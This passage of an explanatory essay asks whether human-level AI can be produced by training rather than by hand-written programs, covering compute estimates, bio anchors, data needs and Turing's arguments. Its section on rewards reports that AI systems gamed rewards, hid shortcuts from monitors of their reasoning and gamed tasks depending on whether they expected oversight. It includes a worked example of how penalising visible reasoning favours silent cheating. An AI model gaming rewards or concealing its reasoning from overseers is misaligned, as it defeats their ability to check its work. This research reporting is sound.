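Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens. Running the network forwards takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the backward pass takes twice as many, which makes six operations. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the total is

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This leaves out the reinforcement learning and any failed or experimental runs.

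| | microgpt | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4,192 | 1.6 trillion |
| Tokens predicted in training | about 7,000 | 33 trillion |
| Training computation | about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP | about 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Length of the weights | 67,000 bits | 6.4 × 10¹² bits |

The last row uses 16 bits per weight for microgpt and 4 for DeepSeek, which stores most of its weights at that precision. At 40 characters a line, the 200 lines Karpathy wrote for microgpt come to 64,000 bits, about as many as the weights set by training.

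Training produced nearly all of the large model. DeepSeek's engineers wrote far more than 200 lines, including software that keeps many chips busy at once. But even a million lines would be 3.2 × 10⁸ bits, and the weights take up 20,000 times as many. Turing's sixty programmers would need about 290,000 years to type the weights. Larger open models already exist, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

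A network can have more weights without needing more code. A single line of microgpt sets the length of the network's internal lists to 16. Changing it to 160 increases the number of weights from 4,192 to 318,400. The bigger network takes more computation to train, and making good use of it requires more names to train on, but nobody has to write the additional weights by hand. Karpathy lists many differences between his program and a commercial model, in areas such as data, hardware and fine-tuning, and says that none of them changes the core algorithm.

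The length of the weights is only an upper limit on the model's description length. Some weights may be redundant, and anyone with the code, data and random starting numbers could in principle reproduce them all. Most of the information in the weights came from the training data, which people mostly wrote for other purposes.

Running the finished model takes little computing power. It performs two operations per token for each of its 49 billion weights, or about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, plus some extra for long documents. Generating 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can write, takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain and a hundredth of his central estimate. The model can't do everything a brain can, but the old argument's first step looks doubtful too, at least for work with text.

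### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods able to use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin in the history of AI. Building in knowledge usually gives better results at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it improves with every new generation of machines, while the built-in knowledge stops helping or even gets in the way. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had put so much work into the losing approach.

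He gave four examples. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through a huge number of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, except that programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. Statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract in a 1970s speech-recognition competition funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. Modern networks learn what to look for and have only a few built-in assumptions, such as that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

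Sutton's examples are less decisive than he suggests. He chose them after the results were known, and chess is better evidence for search than for training, since the 1997 program relied little on learning. The assumption about pictures is also human knowledge, though very general. Hanson had objected to examples like chess, vision and speech when Moravec used them in 1998, because processor speed had always limited progress on them.

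Progress in language has since supported Sutton's argument more strongly than any of his own four examples, because it had seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Lenat's team spent four decades entering common sense by hand because they thought a machine could not get it any other way. Language models learned much of it by predicting text, and they improved as companies used more computation to train them.

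Sutton also accepts much of the old argument. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is close to what Allen and Greaves meant by the complexity brake. But he concludes that people should stop trying to write those contents and should build only the methods that can find them.

### What the search costs

A learning algorithm can be short and still need an impossible amount of computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, her method treats computation as a key bottleneck, which turns a vague question about progress into one about the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed. Nobody knew the right number, so she weighted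 several guesses from biology, called biological anchors.

The simplest anchor compares training to growing up. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, and a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

This assumes that the machine starts with a learning algorithm as good as a child's. Evolution had to find that algorithm first, and another of Cotra's anchors counts the computation in every nervous system along the way. She assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. If a nematode performs around 10⁴ FLOP/s, and evolution ran for about 10¹⁶ seconds (some 300 million years), the total is

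10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra's report gives the same median, 10⁴¹, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* also starts from it. A 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵, which is 10,000 times too high. Even the correct figure depends on a comparison with evolution that assumes engineers would search as blindly as evolution did and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10 per cent.

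Cotra's other main anchors assume that engineers train a network about as large as the brain by current methods. The computation required depends on the horizon, which is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. If each piece of feedback takes an hour of activity instead of a second, each example requires 3,600 times as much computation. With the methods of 2020, her median was about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for a medium horizon and 10³⁸ for a long one, where a single example could last years.

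The table compares these figures with real training runs. The last column shows how long each would take on 100,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at their full rated speed, which real training never reaches.

| | FLOP | Time on 100,000 Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 10 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 days |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 560,000 years |
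| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 1.9 billion years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 1.9 trillion years |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model it estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These estimates are rough because companies rarely publish the data needed to make them. Epoch AI marks its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative. Newer models may well have used more computation than Grok 4.

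Training runs therefore passed the lifetime figure years ago. Google's PaLM, released in 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP but fell far short of an adult's abilities. As much computation as a brain does in 32 years was clearly not enough with the methods of the time. The evolution figure is so large that nobody will reach it with anything like today's chips. If finding the program took that much computation, the old argument's third step would still hold in a new form, with the computation needed for the search replacing the work of programmers.

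### Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra's combined anchors gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review of her report and the argument over it. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI to arrive sooner.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that machines need not use computation as brains do. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but that figure can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because chips and neurons use energy very differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently, so the brain's FLOP was no more useful for predicting the date. The computation a machine needs depends on how much its builders know about making minds, and that knowledge keeps growing. He therefore expected estimates like Cotra's to be too high, and thought researchers would find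 methods that needed less computation long before anyone could afford the ones she described.

Cotra had allowed for better methods, though not for how quickly they would improve. Progress in AI depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions, and a later version of her model by Tom Davidson, with data and projections from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year. Crox found that it was growing 10.7 times a year, because the amount of computation rose 3.6-fold and its efficiency threefold. (The two figures of 3.6 are a coincidence.)

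Over six years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, while growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by 1.5 million. The gap between GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, and the middle of Cotra's range was about twelve powers of ten. Closing it takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

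Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of how quickly methods would improve. She expected them to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200 per cent. She had predicted the growth of spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well. Her main evidence on efficiency was a study of programs that label photographs, which found that matching AlexNet, a network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task, while many remained to be found for language models. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

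*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve fairly smoothly as computation increased, and says that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders disagree, pointing out that since 2024 AI models have improved a great deal by reasoning at length before they answer, which Cotra's model did not cover. The retrospective calls this change important but too small to overturn her approach.

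Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, and the largest mistake was about how fast people learn to get more from the same computation, which he had emphasised. The anchors may also be too high. If methods improved threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is still 250,000 times below the medium-horizon figure. Later models have probably narrowed the gap, but by far less than that factor, yet they already do work that takes people hours.

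### What trained systems had achieved by late 2026

Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years, so Claude's training data contained no proof to copy, and its builders did not program a strategy for finding one. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the project, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The work also proved the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

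Mathematics suits training unusually well, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof and the reward can depend on the result. Ordinary research is harder to check in this way. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents finished the research tasks its staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely with the type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users.

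The 46 per cent is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they presumably kept back many that they expected the agents to fail, so it doesn't mean that AI can do nearly half of a researcher's job. But the tasks are varied and come from real work, and completing them requires reading unfamiliar code, making a plan and recovering from mistakes. The median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that the agents' work was worth having even though they often failed.

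Both achievements came from networks that started with random weights and were trained on text and on tasks that a person or a program could grade. The work did not require mapping a brain or recording its neurons.

### What happens to the third step

The third step of the old argument treats a program's length as a measure of how hard it is to produce. Von Neumann had good reason to fear that a full description of what the brain does would be too long for anyone to write, and DeepSeek's weights are thousands of times longer than the program Turing had in mind. But people wrote only a tiny part of that model. They produced the rest by training, which required a way to measure error and enough computation to reduce it, but didn't require them to specify what the weights would contain.

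Training a model also costs far less than copying a brain would. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The lower estimate for proofreading a map of a mouse's brain is more than $1 billion, and a map of a human brain would cost far more. The training figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and decades of earlier research, so the full cost of developing the model is much higher, but no existing brain emulation can write a working program or answer a question about history.

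Successful networks may have rebuilt parts of the brain's method, as the partial match between language models and brain recordings could suggest. That would not support the third step, which is about how hard the program is to produce. If training finds the brain's method without anyone having to study a brain, the program is not as hard to produce as claimed, however closely it resembles a brain.

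A better defence of the third step is that no trained system yet does everything a brain does. OpenAI's agents failed or needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and producing a mathematical proof is little evidence that a system could look after a child or repair a roof. The third step could still be true of the complete set of human abilities. But the brain's complexity and the length of its program are no longer enough to support it, because training has already produced long programs for many complicated tasks. Anyone who still accepts the step has to explain which abilities training can't produce, or show that preparing the data, tasks and rewards is as much work as reproducing a brain.

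## What training still leaves to its builders

The builders of a trained system must still choose its structure, gather data, set an objective and test it. Some people say that training only shifts the work to these tasks, which they think might take as much effort as reproducing the brain if the machine had to do everything a brain does.

### How much structure to build in

Data alone can't determine what a system learns. The sequence 1, 2, 4 might continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. Both rules fit, so a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same weights to every part of a picture, so once it can recognise a cat on the left it can also recognise one on the right.

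Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that learning machines need far more built-in structure than this. He listed ten candidates, including ways of representing objects, places and causes. He also pointed out that DeepMind had given its program AlphaZero the rules of Go, chess and shogi and a hand-designed method of searching through possible moves, although it had presented the program as mastering the games from scratch.

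Brenden Lake and colleagues had made a similar case in 2017, using the video game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind network practised for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. Later networks came close to the human score but also needed far more practice than a person. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible. Lake and colleagues thought people learn so fast because they already understand how objects and other agents behave, and that some of this understanding is present in infancy.

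The opposing view is that enough data can replace built-in structure. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared convolutional networks, which are built to assume that an object looks the same wherever it appears, with transformers, which mostly lack that assumption. The transformers did worse after training on 1.3 million photographs but slightly better after training on 300 million, so the assumption helped mainly when data were scarce.

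Something similar happened with language. In 2018 Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on simple commands and found that a network that had learned "walk twice" and "jump" could almost never carry out "jump twice". In 2023 they reported that an ordinary transformer could combine words about as systematically as people do, without the built-in rules that the earlier result had seemed to show were necessary. They left the transformer's design alone and changed its training, giving it practice on many small invented languages. People still had to devise that training, so some of the work had moved from designing the network to designing the data.

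Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, wants machines to learn nearly everything but doubts that language models can do it. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He thinks a machine needs a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to:

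s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s is the state of the world, a is an action the machine is considering, and f is the rule it has to learn. A machine with a good f could work out that letting go of a glass will break it, without dropping one. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds models that ignore unpredictable details. Such a model might predict that a car will pass a tree without predicting how each leaf will move.

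In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Michael Guerzhoy (2026) points out that a large enough network could in principle represent a world model. He therefore reads LeCun's argument as a claim that language models can't learn one from a feasible amount of text, which would make the dispute about structure largely one about data.

Sutton's complaint is almost the opposite of Marcus's. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", although people often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of them. He argued that they learn what a person would say in a situation, while an animal learns what happens when it acts. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that imitating people could make a model capable enough to start earning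 rewards and then learn from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it. He accepted that mathematics is different, since a program can work out the consequences of its assumptions without observing the world.

In the following year, models that had started from human text helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and doubled the share of OpenAI's research tasks they could finish. Starting from human text has not yet held them back in work done on a computer. Sutton could still be right about work in which a machine must act and observe the results.

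Whoever is right, the built-in part is probably short. Marcus's list fits on a page, and the genomic bottleneck limits how much evolution can build into a newborn. Finding a structure that works is harder than writing it down, and some researchers expect finding one to matter more from now on. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said an age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

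### How much data a learner needs

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. If all of them were English text, at about three-quarters of a word per token, that would be 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many as the child hears.

In the BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words. In the first year, the winning design beat some models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests, which cover grammar and fairly simple language understanding. Many entrants tried using easy text before harder text, as parents and schools do, but this mostly didn't help. In 2024, models that used more computation tended to do better under the same word limit. Models could be trained on the same text many times, whereas a child can't replay the speech they hear. These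 results suggest that learning grammar takes much less text than current models use, but nobody has trained a model that can do research using only 100 million words of text.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours. The network learned to match the words people spoke with what was in view. It chose the right picture for a word from a set of four about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of objects, so a general learner can pick up some word meanings from very little experience, although a two-year-old can also use words to ask for things.

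LeCun thinks comparisons based on words are unfair to machines because they leave out most of what a child takes in. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, a newsletter linked to an investor in his company, reports his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye has about a million nerve fibres carrying one byte a second, so the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

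All the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, and would take a person 400,000 years to read. Measured in bytes, a small child has received about as much data as the largest language model.

But most of those bytes may not matter. If a person permanently stores about 100 bits a second, the eyes deliver 160,000 times as much as the brain keeps. Children born blind grow up to be as intelligent as other people. Turing argued in 1950 that the example of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, showed that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. So a lack of video is unlikely to be the main reason language models need so much text. Children also inherit useful structure and choose what to look at and touch, and nobody knows how much each advantage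 contributes.

The builders of language models did not have to write the text they train the models on. At 1,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year, writing 25 trillion words would take 12.5 million person-years, about 6,000 times the work that went into Cyc. Some of the text is repeated or machine-made, but people wrote an enormous amount of it, nearly all for other reasons. Builders can't rely on existing data for skills that people rarely record. There are plenty of books about roofing, but very few records of what a roofer's hands feel. To train a machine to repair roofs, someone has to make such recordings, build a realistic simulator, or let machines practise on real roofs.

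### Rewarding the wrong thing

Training improves whatever the builders measure, which may not be what they want. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

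Builders could easily write a better score for a boat race, but a score for good medical advice would be much harder to write. They can instead train a second network to predict which results people prefer. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. After about 900 answers, which took people less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip. At one bit each, the answers contained about as much information as Turing wrote into a program in a day.

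This method can also teach mistakes. In another of the group's experiments, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

A more recent example comes from Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it to check for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or tricks that earn the reward without properly doing the task, was mistakenly applied to this reasoning.

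Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. At the start, the model failed to mention 11.2 per cent of the shortcuts it took. By the end, the figure was 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common:

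1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts were about as common at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the run was small and Google did not release the resulting model.

An invented example shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task, and training compares them by the method DeepSeek used. Two honest attempts fail and earn 0. A third takes a shortcut that earns 1, but loses 0.5 because the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. A fourth takes the same shortcut without mentioning it and earns 1. Subtracting the average reward, 0.375, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.415, gives each honest attempt a score of −0.90, the open shortcut +0.30 and the silent one +1.51. Training then encourages the silent shortcut five times as strongly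 as the open one, and makes the honest attempts less likely.

Google cited the case as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. The policy avoids one mistake, but models can still learn to exploit other weaknesses in a reward. *Why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro games a task depends partly on whether it expects oversight, how capable it thinks the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. So a model that behaves well under one grader may game the task under another.

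Builders also have little theory for predicting what a reward will teach. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes the discussion so far as mostly qualitative argument and introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Testing a program that nobody wrote

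Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary programming, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also thought that anything a machine had learned would be slightly unreliable, because a process that gave completely certain results could not be unlearnt.

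People who can't read a program can only test it by giving it inputs and looking at its outputs, and Turing knew this might reveal little. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. Trained networks are far more regular than a program built to be unpredictable, but they are also much longer.

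A system can pass many tests and still fail in rare cases. If it passes all n randomly chosen tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million cases therefore takes about 3 million tests, and the result applies only to cases like the ones tested.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much an average score can leave out. They wrote 544 questions that people usually find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family share the same logic but differ in details. Each model had six tries at every question.

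The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would be right on four tries at all four questions in a family. If it gets c of its six tries at a question right, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. A single slip matters a great deal. A model that gets 23 of its 24 tries right scores 96 per cent on single tries, but only 5 ÷ 15 = 33 per cent for the family. Averaged over all families, the five best models scored 86 per cent.

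| Model | Single try | All sixteen tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

These scores don't show that the best models are less reliable than people, because nobody measured whether people stayed right over repeated tries and variants. People working alone were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the first question in each family. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so failures should be more common in this test than in everyday use.

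The kinds of mistakes are better evidence of a difference. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical ones, while the models were the other way round. Longer reasoning also helped much less with visual questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. These results partly support LeCun's criticism, although "completely helpless" is too strong for systems that answer most such questions correctly.

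One family of four questions about spatial reasoning shows why testing is so hard. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same question. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that question, but only 11 on the other three combined. A tester who had written only those three would have thought that nearly all the models could do the task.

Testers can also miss an ability they haven't thought to look for. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching cheating. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

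### Learning after deployment

People keep learning at work, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release. One reason is catastrophic forgetting. If the digit reader were then trained only on letters, the training would change the weights it uses to recognise digits, and it would gradually lose that ability. Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of this, but requires repeating a lot of earlier training.

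Networks can also get worse at learning new things. In a 2024 study, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It reached 89 per cent accuracy on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with a single layer of weights. The group largely prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units to random values.

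Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. The two want to build a system with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses. They say it must keep learning because the world is much more complicated than any machine or simulator, so whatever a machine learns will need constant correction. The published experiments used far smaller networks, so it is too early to know whether these ideas prevent forgetting in a system that large.

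*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that a fixed model can still be part of a system that learns. Such a system can keep notes, look up documents, and use anything earlier in the same conversation. Some models can take in a million tokens at once, about as many words as a child hears in five weeks. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's address or the cause of last week's fault, but probably less well for skills, such as riding a bicycle. Companies can also train the next version on the mistakes of the last, but that learning depends on people deciding what to collect and how to grade it.

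### How the remaining work compares with reproducing a brain

The training data come closest to the brain in size. At about four bytes per token, 33 trillion tokens take up 130 terabytes, more than a quarter of the 450 terabytes needed to list a brain's wiring. Those who say the burden has moved are right that builders still had to supply an enormous amount of information. But copying text is cheap, while mapping a human brain would cost about $1 trillion even with the fastest proofreading described so far.

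The work of setting objectives and testing grows with the number of tasks. On a generous estimate, each of the roughly 1,000 occupations that the US Department of Labor describes might need 100 people for ten years to record examples, build simulators, write rewards and check results. That comes to a million person-years, 500 times the effort that went into Cyc. At $200,000 per person-year, it would cost $200 billion, a fifth of the cost of the brain map alone. The remaining work could therefore be very large and still be much smaller than copying a brain. The real figure could be lower if skills carry over from one occupation to another, or if AI does much of the work itself. It could be higher for physical jobs, where practice is slow and mistakes can injure people.

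Copying a brain would avoid some of this work, since the copy would already have a person's structure, knowledge and motives. It would still need testing, because a small copying error might change its behaviour unexpectedly. Employers also hire people without knowing what goes on inside their heads, but they know from long experience which abilities usually go together in people. A machine could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still miscount coffee mugs, so that experience is a poor guide to what it can do.

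The $200 billion estimate assumes that a machine can learn each of these jobs from an amount of data and practice that people could provide. If it can't learn some human ability that way, hiring more people to prepare the training won't help.

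## Whether learning from human behaviour can be proved infeasible

Some programs are practically impossible to learn from examples. Turing thought that his program for the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-digit number with another, was one of them, although it used only 1,000 units of storage. He used it to answer people who thought that human beings can't be machines because nobody has found laws that predict everything they do. If he was right, a machine can follow strict rules that an observer will never discover.

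The observer can get enough information to identify the program but may not be able to use it. If a unit of storage is one bit, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible programs of that length. A sixteen-digit reply carries about 53 bits, so twenty replies would normally be enough to rule out every program that behaves differently from the right one. But if the program scrambles its input well enough, the observer has no better method than trying the programs one after another, and no computer could get through 10³⁰¹ of them. Encryption relies on the same difficulty in using the available information.

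This doesn't show that the brain's program is equally hard to learn. Turing wrote his program to be unpredictable, whereas one that doubled every number could be worked out from a few replies. People also predict each other fairly well, as when a driver expects others to stop at a red light. To prove that machines can't learn human behaviour, someone has to show that it is more like the output of Turing's program than that of the doubling program.

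### An engineer with every advantage

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most explicit attempt at such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program for it exists, but argue that nobody can feasibly find one by learning from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any machine-learning method, present or future, at no cost. Her data contain no errors, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Each item of data pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in that situation. The pairs come from a probability distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no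 longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat guessing. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Ingenia's probability of finding such a program can also be as small as this margin.

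Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them in any given situation. Guessing then works 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and the required margin over guessing is 1/n², Ingenia's program has to work only 1.01 per cent of the time. A program that just met this standard would not pass for a person, yet van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is infeasible for situations of realistic complexity.

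### How the proof works

Their proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives random strings of n bits, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and a length limit k. Either some efficient program of length k or less always gives the right answer, or no program that short is right with a probability above

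1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ))

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and δ is one half, the second term is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the best short program is practically no better than a coin toss. The solver has to determine whether the samples come from the perfectly predictable source or the hopeless one.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, set K equal to k, run her method, and test the resulting program on new samples. She would repeat this many times and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, her method must sometimes find one that beats guessing. Even if it succeeds in only 1 per cent of runs, the chance that 500 runs all fail is below 1 per cent. If no short program beats guessing, her method cannot find one. She could therefore use her best score to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

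The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which answered a question that had been open for about thirty years. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

In their main text, van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as "inherent intractability (formally, NP-hardness)". But NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Ingenia's method uses random samples, so the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that NP ⊄ BPP, which means that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly even by algorithms that use randomness. Guerzhoy names both assumptions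 in his 2026 taxonomy of arguments against language models.

### Why impressive systems are supposed not to count

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that some AI systems already seem human-like. They reply that companies have limited time, so every existing system comes from a fast procedure or from a slow one that someone stopped early. They call these systems decoys and argue that they must differ greatly from people, because neither kind of procedure can solve an intractable problem. They conclude that anyone who finds such a system very human-like is "not testing it critically enough".

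They extend this to single abilities, such as language or perception, because each has to work in an unlimited range of situations. They also reject building a mind one part at a time. If engineers could quickly build the parts and quickly join them, they could quickly build the whole, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

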